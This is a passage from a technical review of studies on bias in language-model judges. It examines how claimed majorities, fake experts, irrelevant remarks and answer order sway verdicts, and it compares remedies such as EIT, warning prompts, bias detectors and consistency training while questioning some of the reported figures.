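### How new the expert claims are

Some of the majority templates used in training mention experts or studies, so a model could learn from them that such phrases don't predict the correct answer. Part of the improvement for Qwen3-1.7B may therefore be ordinary learning from these examples rather than carryover. Retraining without those templates would show how much.

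The placement of the cues supports the case for transfer. The majority claim came at the end of the prompt and the expert claim inside the list of options, so a model that had only learned to skip the majority claim would still have read the expert claim. Wang and colleagues list placement as an uncontrolled difference between the cues and cite the 4.4-point rise for Qwen3-4B as partial reassurance. The smaller model's results are more reassuring because they also show a clear fall in the cue effect.

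### Correct expert claims

In the separate test described earlier, where the expert was always right, Qwen3-4B gained 7.34 percentage points from the expert's advice before training and 12.67 after. Wang and colleagues interpret the increase as a sign that the model verifies the advice, but a model that was independent of the cue would gain nothing. Using good advice may be desirable, but the training was meant to produce independence.

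In the main test, wrong expert claims lowered the trained Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 84.4% to 75.6%. Before training, the drop was smaller, from 77.0% to 73.1%. The trained model may verify some expert claims, but it evidently defers to others, because wrong claims shouldn't lower its accuracy if it verified them all.

In the main test, correct expert claims raised accuracy by 5.5 points before training and by 3.5 after. In the separate test, which measures nearly the same thing, the benefit grew by 5.3 points. If that test had 150 questions, the standard error of the growth is roughly 4 points, so the result is weak evidence of any change.

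In the separate test, the model's accuracy without a cue was also slightly lower after training, whereas it rose by 7.4 points in the main test. Chance could hide part of such a gain in a sample of 150, but the result is another reason not to assume that EIT makes the model better at answering questions.

Correct expert claims still helped Qwen3-4B after EIT in both tests, so the training did not teach it to reject experts altogether. Wang and colleagues nevertheless list excessive scepticism as an open risk, because they tested only one kind of legitimate information.

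### Irrelevant remarks

The paper reports its largest gain on distraction cues, which are remarks such as "The person collects vintage stamps as a hobby". Training raised Qwen3-4B's robustness rate on the test set from 40.6% to 79.7% when such a remark supposedly backed the wrong answer. The table gives the figures behind this gain, in per cent.

| Qwen3-4B | Clean accuracy | Remark on right answer | Remark on wrong answer | Robustness, wrong answer |
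|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation, untrained | 66.2 | 78.8 | 45.9 | 40.6 |
| Validation, EIT | 80.8 | 81.7 | 73.9 | 70.3 |
| Test, untrained | 77.0 | 78.8 | 45.9 | 40.6 |
| Test, EIT | 84.4 | 77.5 | 85.0 | 79.7 |

The untrained model's accuracies with a remark are the same to three digits on the validation and test sets, although the sets cover different subjects and its clean accuracy differs by 10.8 points. Its robustness rates match too (the rate for right answers, which the table omits, is 62.2% on one set and 62.1% on the other). Someone may have copied the validation figures into the test table. Allowing for rounding down, all four of these test figures are possible with the validation set's 246 questions, but none are possible with the test set's 432. This isn't proof, since a few other test figures don't fit 432 questions either, perhaps because the researchers excluded some responses.

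If the figures do belong to the validation set, the 39.1-point difference comes from comparing one set of questions before training with a different set after it. The comparison within the validation set, which shows a gain of 29.7 points, would still be valid.

It is also unclear how a remark about stamps can support an answer. According to the description of the templates, the remark follows all the options and names none of them. Prompts with a "right" remark and prompts with a "wrong" one would then be of the same kind, and a gap of 33 points between them would make no sense. In one case study, however, a question about whether a toxicologist may testify has a note about karate in brackets directly after the wrong option. If the tests used this arrangement, the untrained model strongly preferred whichever option had a note about a hobby.

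Such a preference is possible. In the case study, the untrained model first states the correct legal rule, then raises the possibility that karate is related to the physical evidence, and picks the option with the note. *GSM-Noise*, a benchmark of school maths problems with deliberately untidy wording, also shows that noisy input can impair reasoning in open models, including the Qwen series.

But the size of the effect is hard to believe. A robustness rate of 40.6% is worse than a coin flip on a two-option question. By this measure, a remark about a hobby changed 59 of every 100 verdicts, while a fake majority changed 36. The same untrained model was barely distracted on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. It also kept 91.4% of its answers after a remark on MMLU-Pro, where questions with ten options gave it more answers to switch to.

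The smaller model's figures look more ordinary, with no suspicious duplicates. On the test set, EIT raised Qwen3-1.7B's robustness to a remark on the wrong answer from 62.5% to 68.7% and reduced the cue effect from 9.7 to 4.8 points. On the validation set, the effect fell from 8.7 to 1.2 points. These changes are small but consistent with each other.

Training may have overcorrected Qwen3-4B on the test questions. The trained model scored 85.0% when the remark was on the wrong answer and 77.5% when it was on the right one, so it avoided the option with the remark. On the validation set, it still favored that option by 7.8 points.

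Even if the original weakness was real, training methods other than EIT also remove it. SFT, GroupDRO and IRM all brought Qwen3-4B's accuracy to between 80% and 85% when a remark was attached to the wrong answer. Perhaps any training on these exam questions teaches the model the format and what to ignore in it. Publishing the untrained model's individual answers on the test set, and its answers when the clean prompts are repeated, would settle most of these doubts.

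### The order of the answers

Position bias is the most demanding of the transfer tests because it involves no endorsements. The table gives accuracy before and after EIT in per cent, and the gap between the two positions in percentage points. A judge that ignores the order would have a gap of zero.

| Model and questions | Correct answer first | Correct answer second | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, test | 79.5 → 88.7 | 59.1 → 56.8 | 20.4 → 31.9 |
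| Qwen3-1.7B, validation | 93.5 → 86.9 | 33.3 → 45.9 | 60.2 → 41.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, test | 93.2 → 90.4 | 47.7 → 40.9 | 45.5 → 49.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, validation | 92.3 → 87.8 | 41.0 → 63.0 | 51.3 → 24.8 |

Both models strongly prefer the first option. Training reduced this preference on the validation questions but seems to have increased it on the test questions. The test probably used far fewer than 432 questions, because the accuracies and robustness rates with the correct answer second all fit a sample of 44, apart from one rounding difference. In a sample that small, the change in each model's preference has a standard error of about 11 points, so both increases are weak evidence of a real change. The drop in Qwen3-4B's robustness with the correct answer second, from 38.6% to 36.4%, would be a difference of one question.

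The validation results are more informative because their figures are consistent with the full 246 questions, and the 26.5-point fall in Qwen3-4B's gap is about five standard errors. EIT therefore seems to have weakened position bias on familiar subjects, but it is unknown whether the improvement extends to new ones. The improvement could happen without any transfer from majorities, since a reward for correct answers penalizes a model for picking the first option regardless of its content. Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, in *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO*, train on option order more directly. They group several orderings of the same question and train the model to reason consistently across them.

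Wang and colleagues claim strong transfer only for authority and distraction cues, which they call content-based, and not for position. The ICML version, *Treat Bias as Noise*, makes a broader claim and replaces position with verbosity, a preference for longer text, in its list of biases. Its abstract claims transfer to new subjects and new cues but doesn't mention MedQA, HellaSwag or Llama. It also gives no figures, so it neither corrects the distraction baseline nor shows how much the model improved on verbosity. Replacing position with verbosity doesn't change the results above.

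### Ten options instead of two

The researchers also tested Qwen3-4B on MMLU-Pro's original ten-option format, always with a cue for a wrong answer. The table shows how many answers stayed the same and how accurate the trained model was with the cue.

| Cue for a wrong answer | Robustness, untrained | Robustness, EIT | Accuracy, EIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed majority | 84.4% | 87.2% | 66.5% |
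| Claimed expert | 37.5% | 50.8% | 64.0% |
| Irrelevant remark | 91.4% | 98.4% | 62.5% |

Robustness rose for every cue, but least for majorities, the cue used in training. The untrained model already resisted majorities fairly well in this format, so it had less room to improve. Most of the robustness rates are consistent with a sample of 128 questions. If that was the sample size, the 13.3-point rise for experts amounts to 17 questions and is about twice its standard error, while the rise for majorities could easily be due to chance.

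An expert claim still changed about half of the trained model's answers but, oddly, hardly affected its accuracy. With an irrelevant remark, the model kept 98.4% of its clean answers and scored 62.5%, so its clean accuracy must be between about 61% and 64%. With a wrong expert, it kept only 50.8% of its clean answers but scored 64.0%. Even if every answer it kept was correct, about 13 of every 100 answers must have changed from wrong to right while the expert recommended a wrong option.

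Some of the unexpected changes after bad advice may be chance, and others may come from responses that were unreadable on the clean prompt. The calculation also assumes that all three rows use the same questions. Until somebody repeats the clean prompts, the rise from 37.5% to 50.8% can't be attributed solely to greater resistance to experts.

### Other tasks and models

MedQA and HellaSwag test whether EIT taught the model something specific to MMLU-Pro. In HellaSwag, the model picks the sentence that most plausibly continues a short description, which depends more on common sense than on academic knowledge. Wang and colleagues report improvements on both benchmarks, and cite them as evidence that the model didn't learn to recognise how MMLU-Pro's wrong options are written instead of working out the answer. This shortcut was a reasonable concern because balanced data makes only the majority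 claim uninformative and leaves every other pattern in the options intact.

The improvement doesn't always make the model usable. On HellaSwag with a wrong expert claim, the trained Qwen3-4B still scored below 50%, worse than guessing between the two options. On more than half of the questions, it must have chosen the expert's wrong answer or failed to give a readable one. It also still deferred to experts after training in the main test.

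The researchers also applied EIT to Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from another developer. They again report improvement, but accuracy stayed below 50% with every kind of wrong cue. The relative gain shows that the training signal works outside the Qwen family, but not that the trained model is a reliable judge. The scores may be low because reinforcement learning needs some correct responses to reinforce, and a weak model produces fewer of them on hard questions.

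EIT also helped Qwen3-8B, though less than the smaller Qwen models. Results from three Qwen models and one small Llama can't show how EIT would affect the much larger models that developers now use as judges. Wang and colleagues say that models above 70 billion parameters remain untested.

All the cues come from English templates, and the authors note that influences in real text may be subtler and more varied. They did not test anchoring, where an initial number or opinion pulls later estimates towards it, or framing, where the way a prompt presents the same facts changes the verdict.

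Moving from exam questions to comparing two full written answers is a larger step. On an exam question, the model can solve the problem and look for its solution among the options. Two essays or pieces of advice often have no such solution, so a judge can't check a majority's claim this way. Wang and colleagues leave this test to future work, but it could be run on CALM's 439 existing preference pairs. Adding the majority sentence in support of each answer in turn would show whether EIT also reduces the cue's effect on judgments of open-ended answers. Adding citations to the same pairs would show how EIT affects a judge that marks cited answers down, a tendency that training against deference might not change or might even strengthen.

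## Prompts, detectors and other training methods

Removing the cue before the judge reads the prompt is the most reliable remedy, but it only works if the cue is separate from the answers. Warning prompts, bias detectors and several kinds of training can also raise a judge's accuracy when a cue backs a wrong answer. But most experiments on these methods never test cues that back the correct answer, so part of the gain may come from judges rejecting whichever answer the cue backs instead of ignoring the cue.

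### Removing the cue

Whether a developer can remove a cue depends on where it is. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, write a biased judge's verdict as

$$J = f\big(\{Q(I,R_i)\},\ \{Z_i\},\ C\big),$$

where $I$ is the instruction, $R_i$ are the answers, $Q(I,R_i)$ is the quality of each answer, $Z_i$ stands for irrelevant features of an answer such as its tone, and $C$ is the text around the answers. An unbiased judge depends only on $Q$. A claimed majority belongs to $C$, because the answers are the same without it. A fake citation belongs to $Z_i$, because it is part of an answer.

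Developers can usually leave the cues in $C$ out of the prompt, because vote counts, star ratings, authors' names and earlier reviewers' scores tend to come in separate fields. This guarantees epistemic independence from these cues, since the judge never receives them, and it takes almost no effort and no training. Comments in program code are a borderline case because they are part of the submission. A judge that only decides whether the program is correct can do without them, but a judge of readability needs them.

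Features in $Z_i$ are harder to remove without changing the answer. If an answer about vaccines begins with "as most doctors now accept", the phrase may be an attempt to impress the judge or a true and relevant statement. Deleting citations removes evidence that a judge of factual quality should check. Howell and colleagues found in their study of peer review that hiding authors' names doesn't always work.

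A filter will also miss some cues. Suppose a majority claim has a cue effect of 20 points and a filter catches 90% of such claims. The average effect falls to 2 points, which may be good enough for cues that appear by accident. But somebody who wants to influence the judge can look for wording that the filter misses, which still has the full 20-point effect.

### Warnings, examples and self-reflection

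If the cue has to stay in the prompt, the cheapest remedy is to tell the judge about it. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* tests three ways of doing this:

- A warning prompt covers majorities, authorities, the order of the options and distractions. It tells the model to make up its own mind before looking at what others think, and to check facts itself because titles and citations can mislead.
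- A self-reflection prompt names no particular bias. It asks the model to check whether its reasoning is biased and to adjust it if so. Developers can use it when they don't know which cues to expect.
- The third method gives the model five worked examples for each bias. In one of them, a Harvard professor claims that Na is the symbol for nitrogen, and an explanation follows of why the answer is sodium.

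The five models from the paper's main experiments judged pairs of responses from the Truthy-DPO dataset and answered ten-option chemistry questions. The cue always backed a wrong answer. The table gives the models' average accuracy in per cent, and the clean accuracy figures come from the main experiments.

| Cue and questions | Clean | Cue, no remedy | Warning | Self-reflection | Five examples |
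|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, preference pairs | 64 | 47 | 66 | 57 | 74 |
| Majority, chemistry | 50 | 50 | 48 | 58 | 54 |
| Authority, preference pairs | 65 | 64 | 66 | 65 | 78 |
| Authority, chemistry | 55 | 39 | 53 | 55 | 51 |

A remedy that only removed the cue's influence would return accuracy to its level without the cue. This is roughly what happened in chemistry, where false authorities lowered the models' accuracy by 16 points and each of the three remedies restored between 12 and 16 points. On preference pairs, a false majority lowered accuracy by 17 points. The warning made up for that loss too, while self-reflection restored 10 points.

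On preference pairs, the worked examples raised accuracy to 10 points above the clean level with a false majority and 13 points above it with a false authority, although the false authority had lowered accuracy by only one point. The examples may have made the models better judges in general, or they may have trained them to reject whichever answer the cue supports, since the majority and the professor are both wrong in the published samples. With two options and a false cue, a model that always did this would score 100%. Testing the same prompts without a cue and with a correct cue would distinguish between these explanations, but the paper reports the remedies' accuracy only with false cues.

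In chemistry, the false majority had not lowered average accuracy, so the 8 points gained through self-reflection can't be a recovery from it. The oddest result in that row is for Llama 3.3 70B, which scored 35% on clean prompts, 43% with the false majority and 81% after the five examples. Opposing the majority can't explain the jump to 81%. If the researchers picked the majority's answer at random from the nine wrong options, it would match the model's own mistake on only about 7 of 100 questions. DeepSeek-R1 also scored 81% in that condition, so one of the two figures may be a copying error.

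The paper's stated reason for choosing Truthy-DPO and chemistry is that the models were most vulnerable there. But in its main experiments, a false majority lowered scores by an average of 17 points on Truthy-DPO and by between 19 and 38 on the other three preference datasets. It is therefore unknown how well the remedies work where majorities lower scores the most.

Self-reflection helped reasoning and ordinary models about equally, although the paper concludes that it is especially effective for reasoning models. Averaged over the four rows of the table, it raised accuracy by 9 points for the two reasoning models and 8 points for the three ordinary ones. On preference pairs, worked examples helped ordinary models slightly more than reasoning models, by 28 points compared with 24 for majorities and 14 compared with 12 for authorities. Neither the warning nor self-reflection reduced position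 bias. On preference pairs, the models' average accuracy was 4 points higher when the correct answer came second, and this gap grew to 6 points with the warning and 9 with self-reflection.

Warnings are less useful for small models. Wang and colleagues put a reworded version of the same warning before each question as a baseline for EIT. It reduced the effect of claimed majorities but also lowered clean accuracy by nearly 2 points on the test questions. On the validation questions, Qwen3-4B's clean accuracy fell by 25 points, though unreadable answers probably explain part of that loss.

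With expert claims, the warning even seems to have made Qwen3-4B more deferential. This may be because the instruction is to "critically evaluate credentials and citations" rather than to ignore experts, and a note such as "Field experts recommend option B" contains no credentials to evaluate. Wang and colleagues didn't test an instruction to decide as if the note were absent, which might work better.

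### A second model that flags biased verdicts

Developers can also check each verdict after the judge has given it. Ye and colleagues recommend prompting a model to look for bias. Yang, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, instead trained a separate model to do this, the Reasoning-based Bias Detector. Because the judge itself doesn't change, the detector also works with commercial models that developers can't retrain.

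The researchers built examples of consensus bias by taking pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena and adding a sentence claiming that 90% of people prefer the worse one. A verdict counts as biased if the judge was right without the sentence and wrong with it. They built similar sets for position, emotional tone and length. In the length set, the correct answer to a maths problem is only the final number, while the wrong answer includes a full worked solution.

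A reasoning model then acted as the teacher. It received the prompt with the cue, the judge's verdict, the judge's name and the type of bias to look for. It wrote an analysis that compared the answers, considered how susceptible the judge was likely to be, and ended with "yes" or "no". The researchers kept about 1,670 analyses whose answer was correct and trained four detectors, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, to imitate them.

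In use, the judge gives a verdict and the detector checks it for bias. If the detector finds any, the judge reads the detector's analysis and decides again. This repeats until the detector finds no bias or the process reaches a set number of rounds.

Biased verdicts are hard to detect because bias depends on what the judge would have chosen without the cue, and the detector's input doesn't include that choice. The detector has to infer it from the answers and from information about the judge. In a published example about the thymus and the thyroid, the detector's reasoning is that GPT-4o-mini is a smaller model and might therefore rely on the majority. A developer who can delete the cue can check more directly by running the judge again without it.

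### What the detector achieves on majorities

The 8-billion-parameter detector raised accuracy by an average of 18.5 percentage points and "consistency" by 10.9 points across eight judges. Yang and colleagues define consistency as the share of questions the judge gets right both with and without the cue, which differs from the consistency rate in earlier sections. The accuracy average excludes position bias, and two thirds of it comes from the unusual length test, where accuracy rose by 37.2 points.

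For claimed majorities, accuracy rose by 9.9 points and consistency by 4.1. The next table breaks this gain down as percentages of all questions. The last row is the difference between the first two, and the changes are calculated from unrounded figures.

| Average of eight judges, false majority | Without detector | With detector | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right with the cue | 54.8 | 64.6 | +9.9 |
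| Right with and without the cue | 53.8 | 57.9 | +4.1 |
| Right with the cue, wrong without it | 1.0 | 6.8 | +5.8 |

More than half of the gain comes from questions that the judges got wrong even without a cue. By the researchers' definition, a wrong verdict on such a question is not biased, and a perfect detector would have left it unchanged. The detector's analysis compares the two answers, so it may give the judge a useful second opinion. It may also push the judge away from the majority's answer, which always helps when the majority always backs the worse one. The gain in consistency, 4.1 points, is a better measure of how much bias the detector corrected. It is about a third of the 12.5% of verdicts that a false majority spoiled.

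A further test suggests that the detector doesn't flag a judgment merely because it agrees with the majority. On a set of Chatbot Arena pairs built so that the majority is always right, a detector trained only on "yes" and "no" labels misclassified most examples, while the one trained on written analyses remained accurate. The test measured only the accuracy of the detector's labels, not the judges' accuracy after they reconsider.

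The written analysis also helps the judge. Telling GPT-4o only whether the detector had found bias raised its accuracy with a false majority from 51.8% to 53.6%, and adding the analysis raised it to 59.0%. Showing the judge a comparison of the answers by the same model, with no mention of bias, could reveal whether it benefits from the warning about bias or from the comparison.

When shown a false majority, Llama 3.1 70B scored 65.6% on its own, 66.4% with a warning prompt that included examples, and 71.0% with the detector. The researchers also tested Prometheus 2, a model fine-tuned for judging, which scored only 1.4%. They attribute this to sensitivity to majorities, but a technical problem such as unreadable verdicts seems at least as likely. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, a majority claim changed only about a quarter of a smaller Prometheus model's correct verdicts to wrong ones.

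The evidence for transfer is weaker. On majority claims in two other benchmarks, LLMBar and JudgeBench, the 8-billion-parameter detector raised average accuracy by only about 2 points. The 14-billion-parameter version raised it by 7 and 5 points. Other tests combined a false majority with a preference for long answers, or moved the length test from maths to factual questions. All of these tests involve biases the detector was trained on. Its training did not include experts or citations, so the tests don't show whether it would detect a fake expert.

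The detector generates about 470 tokens per verdict. This took 6.6 seconds when it processed one example at a time and 1.5 seconds with a faster setup. The researchers estimate the added cost at $2.38 per thousand verdicts with GPT-4o as the judge, which is within the range that Lukassen and colleagues report for the judging itself.

### Training on answers that carry a bias

Zhou and colleagues train the judge itself and test it on their own benchmark, JudgeBiasBench. The benchmark covers twelve biases in four groups: superficial features of an answer, context, the order of the answers, and signs of the writer's gender or race. Two of the twelve match the cues in this report. The *bandwagon* test adds a claim that a majority favors the worse answer, and the *authority* test inserts references into that answer.

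The pairs come from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people chose the better of two responses. For the authority test, Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote the worse response to include references and the better one to leave them out. A stronger Gemini model then checked that the better response was still better, and 380 pairs passed. The bandwagon test uses 500 pairs without rewriting the responses.

The main measure is the *bias sensitivity rate*, the share of originally correct verdicts that turn wrong once the bias is present. A judge that ignores a cue scores close to zero, but so does a judge that always opposes it. The rate also includes some changes due to chance.

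The researchers built the training data from a different collection of preference pairs. GPT-4o wrote additional rejected answers that contain subtle errors and strongly display one of the biases, for example a wrong claim with an impressive reference. For majority claims, the answers stay the same and the added sentence supports the rejected one. GPT-4o also checked the results and discarded 11.9% of them. The main training set for generative judges has one biased pair for every four ordinary ones.

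Generative judges first learn from 100 examples per bias in which GPT-4o reasons to a verdict. They are then trained with GRPO, with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict, 0 for a wrong one, and a deduction of 0.5 for a badly formatted response.

Discriminative judges, which give each answer a score, learn through *contrastive learning*. The training raises the score of the preferred answer $r^+$ relative to the ordinary rejected answer $r^-$ and the biased rejected answers $\tilde{r}_i^-$ at the same time:

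$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{s(r^+)/\tau}}{e^{s(r^+)/\tau} + e^{s(r^-)/\tau} + \sum_i e^{s(\tilde{r}_i^-)/\tau}}.$$

Here $s$ is the score and $\tau = 0.5$ controls how strongly score differences affect the loss. Suppose the preferred answer scores 2, the ordinary rejected one 1 and a biased one 1.5. The fraction is 0.67 and the loss is 0.41. If the judge lowers the biased answer's score to 0.5, the loss falls to 0.17. The judge therefore learns to give low scores to answers with features such as fake references. Majority claims are not used here, because these judges score each answer separately.

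### Results on JudgeBiasBench

The table shows the results, in per cent, for judges based on Qwen2.5-7B. RewardBench and JudgeBench are general tests of judging ability. A generative judge gets credit on them only if it picks the better answer in both orders of presentation, so guessing would score about 25%.

| Judge | Original pairs | Biased pairs | Bias sensitivity | RewardBench | JudgeBench |
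|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Generative* | | | | | |
| Untrained | 71.8 | 61.4 | 26.9 | 68.3 | 37.1 |
| Trained without biased data | 73.1 | 64.9 | 20.7 | 80.4 | 53.4 |
| Trained with biased data | 72.1 | 77.4 | 10.8 | 79.7 | 49.7 |
| *Discriminative* | | | | | |
| Ordinary training | 77.0 | 56.9 | 33.3 | 89.9 | 60.9 |
| Contrastive, with biased data | 75.5 | 80.5 | 12.2 | 90.6 | 58.3 |

Training on biased data greatly reduces bias sensitivity, but these figures combine all the biases that apply to each type of judge, so they don't show how much the judges improved on consensus or authority. Before training, the generative judge's sensitivity was 31.0% for claimed majorities and 20.9% for fake references. These two tests make up only a fifth of the benchmark. Its combined sensitivity could still have fallen to 10.8% with no improvement on either test if the average for the other ten biases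 had fallen from 27% to 7%, though that is unlikely.

The trained judges also score higher on the biased pairs than on the original ones. The generative judge gained 5.3 points when the bias was present, while the untrained model lost 10.4. A judge that ignored the bias should score about the same on both sets, so the generative judge seems to have learned to treat references, confident wording and claimed majorities as signs of a bad answer.

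In the training data, majority claims always back the rejected answer, which rewards the judge for opposing them, as in Wang and colleagues' ablation with only wrong cues. JudgeBiasBench never attaches a majority claim or a reference to the better answer, so it can't show whether a judge now rejects good answers because of them. The problem could be serious for references, since most of the judges in Lukassen and colleagues' retest already marked down answers with fake citations.

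In Wang and colleagues' ablation of EIT, rewarding only accuracy on balanced data hardly made the model more robust to wrong cues. By contrast, in Zhou and colleagues' experiments, GRPO with little more than a reward for accuracy reduced bias sensitivity from 26.9% to 12.7% without the preparatory SFT, while that SFT alone only reduced it to 26.4%. One difference is that opposing the cue increases the expected reward in Zhou and colleagues' data but not in balanced data. This fits the idea that judges stop deferring sooner when training rewards them for opposing the cue. However, the two studies used different models and tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive.

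The judge trained with biased data was much better at general judging than the untrained model. However, it scored 1 to 4 points lower on each of four general benchmarks than a judge given the same training without biased data, which is the fairer comparison. Adding more biased data, so that biased and ordinary pairs were equal in number, lowered the RewardBench score from 79.7% to 75.2% and did not further reduce bias sensitivity.

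### Synthetic opinions and consistency training

Training on uninformative opinions predates EIT. In *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) turned examples from public language tasks into true or false claims and added a user's opinion unrelated to whether the claim was true. Fine-tuning on the correct answers made Google's PaLM models less likely to follow users' opinions on new prompts. The principle is the same as with conflict data, but the method is SFT and the cue comes from the user, not a third party.

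Consistency training instead uses the model's own behaviour as the target. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, had a model answer a clean prompt and then trained it to give the same response when the prompt contained a cue. If $y$ is the response to the clean prompt $x$ and $b$ is the cue, the training minimizes

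$$-\log P(y \mid x, b).$$

This method trains for epistemic independence almost directly. It does not train the model to oppose cues, because the target is the same whether the cue is right or wrong. It also needs no answer key, which makes it useful for essays and other work that lacks one. The drawback is that the model learns to repeat its own mistakes. If the training succeeds, a judge that is wrong on 30% of clean prompts will also be wrong on about 30% of prompts with a cue.

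Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to resist one bias, in which the user suggests an answer. Biased reasoning fell by 86% on new tasks with the same bias and by an average of 37% on biases not used in training. Neither Chua nor Wei and their colleagues trained a judge to resist majority claims.

Zheng and colleagues' permutation-aware GRPO applies a similar idea to position bias. It does not address consensus or authority bias, because reordering the options does not make a majority or expert claim less persuasive.

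### Comparing the methods

The last table lists these methods alongside EIT. It shows percentage accuracy before and after each remedy when a cue backs the wrong answer. An asterisk marks accuracy gains that are not comparable with EIT's. The studies behind them did not report accuracy with a correct cue, so part of the gain could come from models opposing the cue. A dagger marks figures that combine several biases. Because the studies used different models and questions, even unmarked figures from different rows can't be used to rank the methods.

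| Method | Training data | Cues tested | Accuracy | Robustness | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the cue | None | Any that can be separated from the answers | Same as clean | Complete for the cues removed | Only to cues that the filter catches |
| Warning prompt, five models | None | Majority (pairs); authority (chemistry) | 47 → 66\*; 39 → 53\* | Not reported | Names each bias in advance |
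| Self-reflection, five models | None | Same | 47 → 57\*; 39 → 55\* | Not reported | Names no bias |
| Five examples, five models | None; examples in the prompt | Same | 47 → 74\*; 39 → 51\* | Not reported | Examples match the cue tested |
| Bias detector (8B), eight judges | 1,670 analyses of four biases | Majority | 55 → 65\* | Right with and without the cue: 54 → 58 | About +2 points accuracy on two other benchmarks |
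| GRPO with biased answers, Qwen2.5-7B | Pairs with the bias on the worse answer | Twelve biases, including both | 61 → 77\*† | Correct verdicts lost: 27 → 11† | New questions, same biases |
| Contrastive learning, Qwen2.5-7B | Same, without majority claims | Nine biases, including authority | 57 → 81\*† | Correct verdicts lost: 33 → 12† | New questions, same biases |
| Consistency training, GPT-3.5 Turbo | The model's own clean responses | User's suggestion and other biases | Not comparable | Biased reasoning down 86% on new tasks | Down 37% on new biases† |
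| EIT, Qwen3-4B | Majority claims that are right half the time | Majority | 70 → 83 | Verdicts kept: 64 → 80 | No clear gain with experts; clear gain for Qwen3-1.7B |
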